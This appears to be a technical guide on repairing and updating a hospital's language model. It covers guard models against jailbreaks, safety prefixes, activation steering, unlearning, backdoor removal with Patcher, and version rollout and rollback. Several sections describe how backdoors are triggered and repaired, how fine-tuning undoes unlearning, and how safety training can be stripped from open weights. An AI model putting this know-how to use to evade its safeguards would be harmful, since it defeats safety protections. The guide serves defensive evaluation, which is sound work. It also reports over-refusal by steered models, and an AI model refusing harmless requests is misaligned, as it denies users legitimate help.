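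A hospital can protect its own model with a ready-made guard model, which is a language model trained as a classifier. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared one with six other safeguards against attacks written in fluent language. The guard model reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 74% with no safeguard to 3%, while five of the other six made no clear difference. Choosing an effective safeguard is therefore more important than adding more of them.

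In the same study, the AI model that graded the answers sometimes refused to grade them, mostly when the attack had succeeded. Counting those refusals as safe answers would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each affected safeguard.

If the hospital has no guard model, it could copy the output check in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. The same model checks its answer in a new conversation that contains only the answer and an instruction to look for harm. The attacker's prompt isn't in that conversation, so it can't affect the check directly, though the model may still fail to recognise some harm. The check also delays every response.

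### A learned prefix

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, before doing anything else with it. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. Arif and colleagues put 50 extra embeddings in front of every prompt. They act somewhat like an instruction, but they don't have to correspond to real words, so a computer can adjust them freely until the model behaves better. The prefix is tiny compared with the model:

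```
50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers
204,800 ÷ 7,000,000,000 = about 0.003%
```

The method needs a second model that already behaves well, called the reference model. Ideally, the prefix P would make the flawed model's next-token probabilities match those of the reference model:

```
best P = the P with the lowest average, over many prompts x, of
         KL( reference model given x ‖ flawed model given P and x )
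```

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the reference model gives a 90% chance to a token that starts the list of allergies and 10% to everything else, while the flawed model gives 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.79. If a prefix raised the flawed model's 30% to 80%, the divergence would fall to 0.04.

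Many hosted models don't reveal these probabilities, so the researchers approximate the goal in two stages that need only the reference model's text. The flawed model's weights never change.

**Stage 1: imitation.** The reference model answers a set of prompts. The computer adjusts P so that the flawed model becomes more likely to write the same answers, one token at a time:

```
loss 1 = −sum of log p( next token of the reference answer | P, x, earlier tokens )
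```

**Stage 2: preference.** For each prompt, the computer takes a good answer from the reference model and a bad one from the flawed model. It keeps only pairs where the good answer is acceptable and clearly safer than the bad one, then adjusts P to widen the gap between them:

```
r      = log( p_patched(good) ÷ p_original(good) )
         − log( p_patched(bad) ÷ p_original(bad) )
loss 2 = −log σ( β × r )
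```

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, usually 0.1 in these experiments, sets how strongly the preference counts. At first r is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If P makes a letter that includes the allergy 20 times as likely and a letter that omits it one-fifth as likely, r is ln 20 + ln 5 = 4.6 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49.

Both stages are necessary. The imitation stage alone left the model fluent but nearly as toxic as before, while the preference stage alone made it safer but badly degraded its text. The prefix also worked better when it started as the embeddings of a plain safety instruction, with 82% of prompts producing no toxic answer, compared with 34% when it started as random numbers.

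Training the prefix took about 1.7 GPU hours, compared with roughly 96 for the reference model. The file is 4.71 MB instead of 13 GB, and the prefix slows answers by only 2.5%. The reference model can also belong to a different model family. The hospital could therefore have a good hosted model write letters for invented patients, if the provider's terms allow it, and train a prefix on those letters without sending out any real records.

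On the 320 harmful requests, the prefix reduced unsafe answers to zero on all three models, and every jailbreak attempt failed. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the patched and reference models had identical fluency scores to four decimal places, which suggests that both gave much the same stock refusal. Arif and colleagues don't report how often the patched models refused harmless requests. One of the jailbreak methods was also limited to five queries per attempt.

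Problems appear when a model needs several patches. In one study, researchers trained Llama 2 first to avoid toxic language, then to avoid gender bias, then to refuse harmful requests, and measured how many prompts still led to at least one toxic answer.

| Prefix | Prompts with a toxic answer |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Trained on toxicity only | 43% |
| Then trained on bias | 58% |
| Then also trained on harmful requests | 85% |
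| Three prefixes in a row, each trained in turn | 93% |
| Average of three separate prefixes | 99% |

In these results, each new patch largely undoes the first, although the paper describes its patches as composable. Results with a single prefix also varied, with 12.5% remaining in one experiment and 43% in another. The hospital should therefore treat a prefix as a repair for one fault and retrain it from scratch when another fault appears.

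### Steering internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces intermediate results known as activations. Engineers can record them while the model refuses some requests and answers others, then calculate the average difference. This difference gives a direction, r, associated with refusing. Adding some of it to the activations h makes the model more likely to refuse:

```
new h = h + α × r
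```

Here α sets the strength of the addition. The weights stay the same, and removing the addition restores the old behaviour at once. But the method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so customers of a hosted model can't use it.

The simplest version, AST, steers every request. CAST first checks whether the activations look like those of a harmful request and steers only if they do. AdaSteer varies the strength of the steering by request. AlphaSteer calculates a different steering vector for each request, designed to be close to zero for harmless ones.

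Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested how precisely these methods repair a fault in *PatchBench*. They selected 15,314 of 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections and ran them on eight open models. Software and human reviewers then picked out the clearest cases in which a model had given usable harmful help, leaving 400 confirmed failures, 50 for each model.

Each failure comes with 29 related prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants, including rewordings, translations and misspellings. Ten are harmless, of which five keep the structure of the original request and five reuse its alarming words. After a repair, the model gets two scores:

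- The correction score is the share of the 20 harmful prompts, including the original, that the model refuses.
- The preservation score is the share of the 10 harmless prompts that the model does not refuse.

Suppose a model has explained how to forge a prescription. Harmless prompts might ask how to renew a prescription or how pharmacists recognise forged ones. If the repaired model refuses 18 of the 20 harmful prompts and four of the 10 harmless ones, it scores 90% for correction and 60% for preservation. If the repair of a second failure scores 70% and 90%, the averages are 80% and 75%. A model that refused every prompt would score 100% for correction and 0% for preservation.

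The table shows average results for four small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, except in the last two columns, which are for a much larger model, Llama-4-Scout. "General knowledge" is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Method | Correction | Preservation | General knowledge | Scout: correction | Scout: preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 98.4% | 63.8% | 18.0% | 98.6% |
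| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | 56.8% | 79.7% | 74.8% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | 57.8% | 73.6% | 84.2% |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% | 47.3% | 62.5% | 94.5% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | 62.5% | 44.6% | 94.6% |

The correction score is above zero without steering because the models already refused some variants of prompts they had answered. On the small models, AST corrected the most, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless prompts. A test with only harmful prompts would therefore have ranked AST first, even though it was the least precise method.

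A general test can miss this damage. With CAST, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost only 0.07 percentage points on MMLU, but its preservation score fell by 26.3 points. After any repair, the hospital should test the model on requests that closely resemble those that triggered the fault, as well as on its usual letters. A repair that stopped the office assistant from explaining how to forge a prescription would be a nuisance if it also made the assistant refuse pharmacists' questions about forgeries.

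### Editing and unlearning

Model editing changes a small number of weights to replace one fact with another. Editors first estimate which layers store the fact, then calculate a change that makes the model give the new answer. This can take minutes, and it suits a narrow error such as an outdated name for a medicine. It suits a habit such as leaving out information much less well, because a habit has no single fact to replace.

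Unlearning tries to remove knowledge or behaviour from a model. The usual method trains the model to give lower probabilities to the examples it should forget, while also training it on other examples to keep the rest of its behaviour stable. The best way to judge the result is to compare it with a model that never saw the unwanted data. Many methods look good in ordinary tests because the model stops giving the unwanted answers, but the knowledge may still be in the weights.

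Researchers use a relearning test to check whether removed knowledge can return, fine-tuning the repaired model a little more and then testing it again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a strict version from 2024, in which testers had a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them and asked about the rest. With leading unlearning methods, more than 88% of the lost knowledge of those remaining facts returned.

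Retraining a model on unrelated data can restore abilities that unlearning was meant to remove. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which 10 unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. It reports that unlearning mainly hides knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does.

Newer methods have improved matters without solving the problem:

- *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and normal performance, and its closest rival scored 0.83. Both still suffered when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the forgotten material.
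- The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than several common ones but fell short of retraining.
- *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changed how training updates the weights. In one combination, the model stayed close to one that had never seen the data.

The last result comes from a fairly mild test, which retrained the model on only a tenth of the forgotten examples. An older method, NPO, resisted retraining best in that test, but a model treated with it quickly recovered the knowledge in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, which used the forgotten examples more fully. A claim that a model has forgotten something therefore means little unless it states how much retraining the model withstood.

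An attacker can do this retraining on any open-weight model. The hospital keeps its own copy out of attackers' reach, but the hospital may undo the repair itself, because even harmless fine-tuning on another task can bring unlearned behaviour back. If the letters adapter has memorised patient details, replacing it with one trained on cleaned letters is safer than having it unlearn them. The original model was not trained on those letters, so it doesn't need unlearning.

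### Fine-tuning and removing a backdoor

Safety fine-tuning often trains a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Fine-tuning that stores its changes in an adapter can work slightly better than a prefix. In tests by Arif and colleagues, a typical adapter reduced toxicity by 73% and a prefix by 69%, but the adapter had about 200 times as many parameters and slowed answers by 24%.

The weakness of fine-tuning is that a model may learn to handle the examples while keeping the cause of the fault. Backdoors are the clearest case, because the examples rarely contain the trigger. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, developed a repair for someone who has seen a backdoor cause one unsafe answer but doesn't know the trigger. It works in five steps:

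1. The software takes the reported prompt and the unsafe answer.
2. For each token in the prompt, it calculates how strongly a small change would affect the probability of that answer. Tokens in the trigger should matter most.
3. It sorts the tokens into two groups by this measure and treats the higher group as the trigger.
4. It inserts the suspected trigger into 150 other harmful requests and pairs each with a refusal. It also uses the same requests without the trigger, and 150 harmless ones.
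5. It fine-tunes the model to refuse the harmful requests, with penalties for changing its behaviour on harmless requests or on harmful ones without the trigger.

The researchers used five methods to plant backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared *Patcher* with other repairs. The model's normal task in this test was to judge whether film reviews were positive.

| Repair | Attacks that still succeeded |
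|---|---|
| None | 95–99% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92–97% |
| Model editing (ROME) | 92–97% |
| Unlearning (BAERASER) | 78–97% |
| The prefix method of Arif and colleagues | 20–96% |
| An earlier backdoor repair (Mudjacking) | 10–97% |
| *Patcher* | 0–1% |

*Patcher* left the model's accuracy on reviews at 92–94%, compared with 94–95% before. It also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters, taking about 23 minutes on a machine with four powerful GPUs.

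Removing parts of the method shows why each is needed. Without the examples containing the trigger, at least 88% of attacks still succeeded. A hospital that only gave the model more safety training could expect a similar result. Without the penalties, hardly any attacks succeeded, but the model's accuracy fell to 49%, which is no better than guessing whether a review is positive or negative.

Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker could poison the fine-tuning data but not control the training itself. Other AI models judged whether the attacks succeeded, and no human checked their judgments. *Patcher* also teaches the model to refuse, which would not repair a backdoor that removes allergies from letters, because the doctor needs a complete letter. To adapt the method, someone would have to replace the refusals with correct letters and test it again.

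*Patcher* can remove several backdoors if users report them one after another, but it can't remove one that nobody has noticed. A hospital that finds one planted backdoor in a downloaded model has good reason to suspect others, so replacing the model is still the safer choice.

### Retraining and replacement

Retraining from scratch is the surest repair but also the slowest, and normally only the developer can do it. As a small example of the delay, GPT-5.5 still had a habit of mentioning goblins after OpenAI staff had found the cause.

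Retraining depends on a correct diagnosis. OpenAI had to compare outputs with and without the creatures, find the reward that favoured them and search the training data for more examples.

For the hospital, the equivalent is choosing another model, which means repeating the checks and training a new letters adapter. This can take weeks, so the hospital needs a temporary repair. The replacement may also have different faults.

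### Why results from small models may not carry over

Most of these results come from tests on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models. On these small models, AST had the best correction score and the worst preservation score. On the larger Llama-4-Scout, the pattern nearly reversed. AST refused fewer harmful prompts than AlphaSteer or AdaSteer but preserved almost all harmless answers. Results on small models may therefore not predict how well a method works on a larger one. Scout also uses only part of its weights for each token, so its size may not be the only reason for the difference.

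The faults also differ in how common they are. Arif and colleagues used models that failed on about 70% of harmful requests, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for less than $14,000 on two of the frontier models it tested. A repair that works on common failures may do little about the rare ones that remain after a developer has worked hard on safety.

Detecting rare failures also requires much larger tests. Even if a model gives no unsafe answers to 320 requests, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, because a model with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures in the test. At that rate, a provider handling a million such requests could give 9,000 unsafe answers a day.

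Some of these results may carry over to frontier models better than others. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on large Claude models with real traffic, so their evidence applies directly. *Patcher* worked on a 32-billion-parameter model, which is small by frontier standards, and Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of a planted backdoor after clean training. Outsiders can't try prefixes, steering or unlearning on most frontier models, because they don't have the weights.

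The hospital's model has 8 billion parameters, well within the range that researchers have tested, but its task is different. Nearly all these studies measure refusals or toxic language, and none measures whether a model copies an allergy correctly into a letter.

### A temporary and a lasting repair for the missing allergy

Seven of 50 drafts left out the patient's penicillin allergy. This fault, LF-014 in the hospital's fault list, probably comes from the downloaded model. If 40 of the day's letters are for patients with an allergy and the same rate applies, five or six drafts a day would have this fault.

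Staff should try adding an instruction to list every allergy, which would take minutes. But the model already has instructions to list every medicine, and an instruction that only reduces omissions could make doctors less careful about the ones that remain.

An output check is a better temporary repair. The simplest version would search each draft for the allergies in the patient's record, but it could pass wrong drafts and reject correct ones. If the record listed a penicillin allergy, a draft that said "no allergy to penicillin" would pass because it contains the word "penicillin", and one that correctly said "allergic to amoxicillin and related antibiotics" might fail.

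The records application can avoid most of this problem by printing the allergy list from the patient database at the top of every letter, in a box that the model can't change. Staff can then use the simple search only to warn the doctor when the draft seems to leave out or contradict something in the box. A programmer could probably write this in a day or two, and it would work however the model behaved, as long as the patient's record was correct.

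For a lasting repair, the hospital should replace the model. A model that leaves out an allergy in 14% of drafts may also leave out other facts, such as a scan the patient needs next month, and the hospital does not have a box for every such fact. A prefix or more fine-tuning would be cheaper and might teach the current model to mention allergies, but the hospital would have to find and repair each kind of omission separately. The experiments with several prefixes also suggest that later repairs could damage earlier ones.

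The hospital should therefore test other models on the same invented patients, including some whose records contain important facts that are easy to miss. It should keep the allergy box after it switches models, because the box costs almost nothing and the next model could have the same fault.

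## Releasing a model update and undoing it

Replacing a model that leaves allergies out of patients' letters may introduce errors in letters the old model got right. Smaller changes carry the same risk, including some that don't change the model's name.

### A new component under an old name

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a stricter classifier, customers still requested it by the same name, but the older Opus 4.8 answered any request that the classifier blocked. A customer who had tested Fable 5 on debugging work on 10 June could no longer rely on those test results.

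An answer depends on every part of the system that handles the request, so the hospital should give these parts one shared version number and release them together.

| Part | A change that leaves the model's name alone | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer replaces files in its public folder | Anything the model does may change |
| Adapter | Staff train it on another year's letters | New habits, or memorised patient details |
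| Instructions and template | Someone adds a line asking for shorter letters | The model drops a test result |
| Guardrails | A provider tightens its classifier | More harmless requests fail |
| Retrieval index | A new program converts passages into numbers | Different guidelines reach the prompt |
| Inference server | A new version adds numbers in another order | Slightly different wording |
| Numerical precision | Staff store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 | Some answers change |

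Storing the hospital's 8-billion-parameter model at lower precision shrinks it from about 16 gigabytes to 4 by rounding every weight, so the hospital should test the smaller copy as a new model.

NSA and its partners advise keeping models, parameters, configurations, data and tests in a version control system, which records every change. The tests belong there because scores of 93% last month and 95% this month can't be compared if someone replaced the hard test cases in between.

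### Two versions that are both right 90% of the time

Suppose the old and new versions each draft letters for the same 1,000 invented patients, and each gets 900 right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The averages are identical, yet 50 patients who had correct letters now have wrong ones. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each of these a negative flip, and measure them as a share of the cases the old version got right:

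```
negative flip rate = 50 ÷ 900 = 5.6%
```

With the same two averages, there could be anywhere from 0 to 100 negative flips. If real patients resembled the invented ones, 50 flips in 1,000 would mean about 15 newly wrong letters on a day with 300 discharges. Doctors may also have learned where the old model tends to make mistakes, which would make them more likely to miss one that appears elsewhere.

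Staff should read the changed letters as well as count them, because a new version that improves the wording of 50 letters but leaves an allergy out of two is worse than the old one.

Small differences between two versions may be due to chance. Suppose the new version got 30 letters wrong that the old version got right, and 20 right that the old version got wrong. If the two versions were equally good, each of these 50 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would happen about 20% of the time.

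The old version may also give different answers for the same patient, because its output is partly random. Staff can measure this by running the old version twice on the same patients and counting the flips between the two runs. Only flips beyond that number are evidence about the update. Customers of hosted models used to reduce the randomness by setting the temperature parameter to zero, but Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company removed the parameter from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, so they now have to repeat each test more often.

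### What recent updates broke

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of four model families grade how well a passage answered a search query. They kept the prompts the same and compared the grades with those given by people.

Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of the grades from right to wrong. The share was 5.7% from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5, although the newer version was more accurate overall, and 22.6% from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Llama 3.1 was much more accurate than Llama 3, but it got wrong more than a quarter of the grades that Llama 3 got right. Random variation probably doesn't explain this, because three runs of each Gemini Flash model gave almost the same totals.

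The same update can also help one application and harm another. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, exact agreement with people fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under one prompt and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. A hospital therefore can't judge an update by published benchmarks or by another hospital's experience with different prompts.

If staff could predict which cases an update will break, they could test only those. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of these failures in updates to open-weight models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A model's confidence in its answer was most useful for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while changes in the probabilities it gave to each token helped more often with harder mathematics and code. No sign worked best for every task or every update, so staff still have to rerun the whole test set.

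A person can ignore an extra sentence in a model's answer, but a program that reads the answer may crash. In a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some versions added explanations to answers that should have contained only code, and another wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a company search tool whose prompts had passed every test on GPT-4-32k. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%.

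Fine-tuning creates a new version too, and it can weaken the developer's safety training. Zingg and colleagues report that people who have a model's weights can remove that training cheaply. Even harmless fine-tuning can bring back abilities that unlearning had hidden. These results don't show how much an ordinary letters adapter would weaken safety. The hospital can measure that by running the same harmful requests and prompt injections with and without the adapter. If the adapter leads to more unsafe answers, staff should not release it, even if it writes good letters.

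### How many tests are enough

Suppose the new model drafts letters for 300 different invented patients and never leaves out an allergy. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. A model with that rate would pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule it out at the usual 95% confidence:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
```

In 100,000 requests, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 failures. The hospital would draft that many letters in about 11 months.

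If the model passes every test, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. If it fails once, the hospital needs more tests to support the same claim.

| Highest failure rate the hospital would accept | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real work. Ten drafts for each of 30 patients are not 300 independent tests, because all ten may succeed or fail for the same reason. A test of allergies should include only patients who have an allergy.

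Staff can't check 30,000 letters by hand, but a program can check whether each allergy and medicine in an invented record appears in the draft. The hospital can't measure rare failures that a program can't recognise, so for those it depends on the doctor's review and on controls such as the allergy box.

### From invented patients to every ward

A staged release exposes few patients to a fault that the tests missed. Staff should write down the limits before they see any results.

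| Stage | Who sees the new drafts | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Testers | A score below the agreed limit |
| Comparison with the old version | Testers | A newly missing allergy or medicine |
| Copied traffic | Nobody on the wards | Errors that the invented patients did not reveal |
| Trial on two wards | About 30 patients' doctors a day | One dangerous error, or more corrections than before |
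| All wards | Every doctor | The same |

In the copied-traffic stage, the clinical gateway sends each real prompt to both versions, but doctors see only the old version's draft. This reveals problems with inputs that invented records lack, such as unusual abbreviations and very long notes. The copies contain patient data, so the new version needs the same isolation and log rules as the old one. With an agent, a copied request could book a second appointment unless the new version's actions go to a dummy system.

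At this stage, it is fairer to check both versions' drafts against the facts in the patient's record than to compare their wording with the signed letters. Each signed letter began as the old version's draft, so that comparison would favour the old version.

The two trial wards would produce about 300 letters in ten days. A fault that affects one letter in 100 would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects one letter in 1,000 would have only a 26% chance, and a doctor would still have to notice it. The wards should also treat different kinds of patients, since a trial on a maternity ward would reveal little about letters for elderly patients who take a dozen medicines.

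The old version should stay loaded until the new one has run everywhere for a few weeks, so the gateway can switch back in seconds. NSA and its partners recommend preparing automated rollbacks and keeping a person involved as a failsafe. A script can safely switch back when error messages surge, but someone who understands the letters should judge whether a rise in corrections is serious.

### Changes that a hosted model's customers don't see

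Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model's full name never change. It says it can still change the request router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks tokens, and that this occasionally alters behaviour slightly. Such a change may explain why, in *Test Before You Deploy*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day but failed one the next.

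*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints (addresses where providers serve a particular model). Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. Over more than four months, the checks found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, so renting an open-weight model from a provider doesn't give the hospital the same stability as keeping its own copy.

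This check costs only about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but many providers don't reveal the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the answers, and tests it on 131 endpoints. The method relies on a low temperature, so it may be harder to use with providers that remove the temperature setting.

Neither method shows whether a change matters to the hospital. A simpler routine is to send the office assistant the same 50 requests every night and alert staff when the pattern of answers shifts. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends similar "canary" tests, as well as using fixed model versions and repeating the full evaluation after even a minor update. The hospital should keep these tests on its own machines because a hosted tool can be withdrawn. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its hosted evaluation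 tool to close on 30 November 2026.

### Fixed versions and retirement notices

Providers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones, and their retirement rules differ widely. The Google column covers its developer API.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Full names keep the same weights, but some short names for older models can move | Offers dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 | Offers named versions, but "latest" names move |
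| Notice | At least 60 days | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants and as little as 2 weeks for previews | From the same day to over three months in 2026 |
| After retirement | Requests fail | Requests fail, though some customers may be able to buy continued access | Requests fail or go to a newer model |

OpenAI allows itself to move faster for safety or legal reasons. It also gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that both would shut down on 14 January. Customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. OpenAI will close self-service fine-tuning to its remaining customers on 6 January, so a customer who waits for the shutdown won't be able to train a replacement there.

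Google's rerouting can replace a model that the customer deliberately chose. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for it to 3.8 Flash eight weeks later, on 8 October. This update turned 2.3% of grades from right to wrong in the tests by Yu and colleagues. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, lists a bigger jump on 1 December, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash, with changes that could break existing applications.

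A cloud company that resells a model may follow different rules from the model's developer. Anthropic warns that Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate. According to Google's rules in May, requests to a retired model on its cloud service typically returned an error.

Rerouting keeps an application running, whereas an error stops it but makes the change obvious. For office emails, rerouting is probably less disruptive. For anything the hospital has tested carefully, an error is safer, provided the gateway then switches to another tested model. If a provider's response names the model used, the gateway should check that it matches the one requested.

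### When the old version is the safer one

A newer model may be better in general but worse at the hospital's task. One developer wrote on Google's developer forum, in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the only model that did a particular job reliably, and that Gemini 3 Flash invented information 90% of the time on the same task. This comparison is one person's account. Google shut the preview down on 31 March 2026, three weeks after announcing the date, so the developer could not keep using it.

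Sheng and Lu outline a compromise in which the new model handles most requests and the old one handles those that look risky. This approach requires both versions to stay available and access to their internal calculations, which rules out most hosted models.

Nobody can take away the old version of a downloaded model, and its weights don't degrade, but it becomes harder to run safely over time. The developer stops investigating its faults, more people learn how to jailbreak it, and a new inference server may no longer support its design. Keeping an old, vulnerable server just to run it would expose patient records.

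The choice depends on who can send the model text. Only doctors use the letters system, so a widely known jailbreak matters less there than a missing allergy, and the hospital could reasonably keep an older model that copies allergies more reliably. Attackers can reach a public chatbot at any time, so avoiding the same jailbreak might be worth a few more ordinary mistakes. In either case, the hospital should keep the surrounding software patched, test the old model against new attacks, and set a date to review the decision. If neither version meets the limits, staff should switch the feature off until one does.

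### The withdrawal of June 2026

A notice period can't help when a government orders a model offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time (11:21 p.m. in Paris) on Friday 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.

The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, Xinhua reported. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services the next day, after 19 days offline. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those services to restore it.

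Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. A customer who had already tested Opus 4.8 could have switched that evening, but one with no substitute had to choose and test a model over the weekend while the application was down. A substitute from the same provider takes the least work to set up, but it would not help if the provider suspended the hospital's account or had a general failure. The office assistant should therefore also have a substitute from another provider, or an open-weight model on the hospital's own machines.

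The substitute model needs its own instructions, guardrails, access keys and test results, because the main model's may not suit it. It also needs enough capacity and acceptable contract terms. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, so a hospital that had promised its staff no retention could not have switched to that model in an emergency.

Every month, staff should rerun the tests on the substitute and let it handle real office requests for an hour, which would reveal expired keys and missing firewall rules. They should also track its retirement date. A customer who had kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 in reserve since the summer would have lost it on 30 November.

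### When going back is unsafe

Returning to the old version is usually the fastest way to stop a fault, but the hospital may have replaced that version for a good reason.

| Fault in the new release | What the old release would bring back | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| The inference server crashes | A server flaw that attackers are exploiting | Use the tested substitute on a patched server |
| The adapter writes clumsy letters | An adapter that repeats details from old letters | Run the model without an adapter, if it passed the tests that way |
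| The retrieval index misses guidelines | Deleted letters and outdated access rules | Rebuild the index from current documents |
| The classifier blocks harmless requests | A guardrail with a published bypass | Adjust the new classifier |

Before each release, staff should test the old weights on the new inference server. If the new model fails, they can then restore the old weights without restoring the old server's flaws. The nightly script that compares running software with the list of known flaws should also check archived releases and mark any that staff should not restore. To restore an old release on the rented server, staff would also have to accept its attestation measurement again, which they should refuse to do if they withdrew it because of a flaw.

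Rolling back a model also changes individual answers. When Yu and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 with Llama 3, 21.8% of the grades were right with the newer version and wrong with the older one. After several months, the hospital's instructions and its doctors' habits will have adapted to the new version, so staff should run the fixed tests again before a rollback unless patients are in immediate danger.

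A rollback does not correct letters that have already been sent. Suppose staff discover, ten days after a full release, that the new version leaves a follow-up scan out of 1% of letters. It has drafted about 3,000 letters by then, so about 30 patients may not know that they need a scan. Because the operations log records the model version for each request, staff can find all 3,000 letters, compare them with the scans listed in the records, and contact the affected patients and their family doctors.
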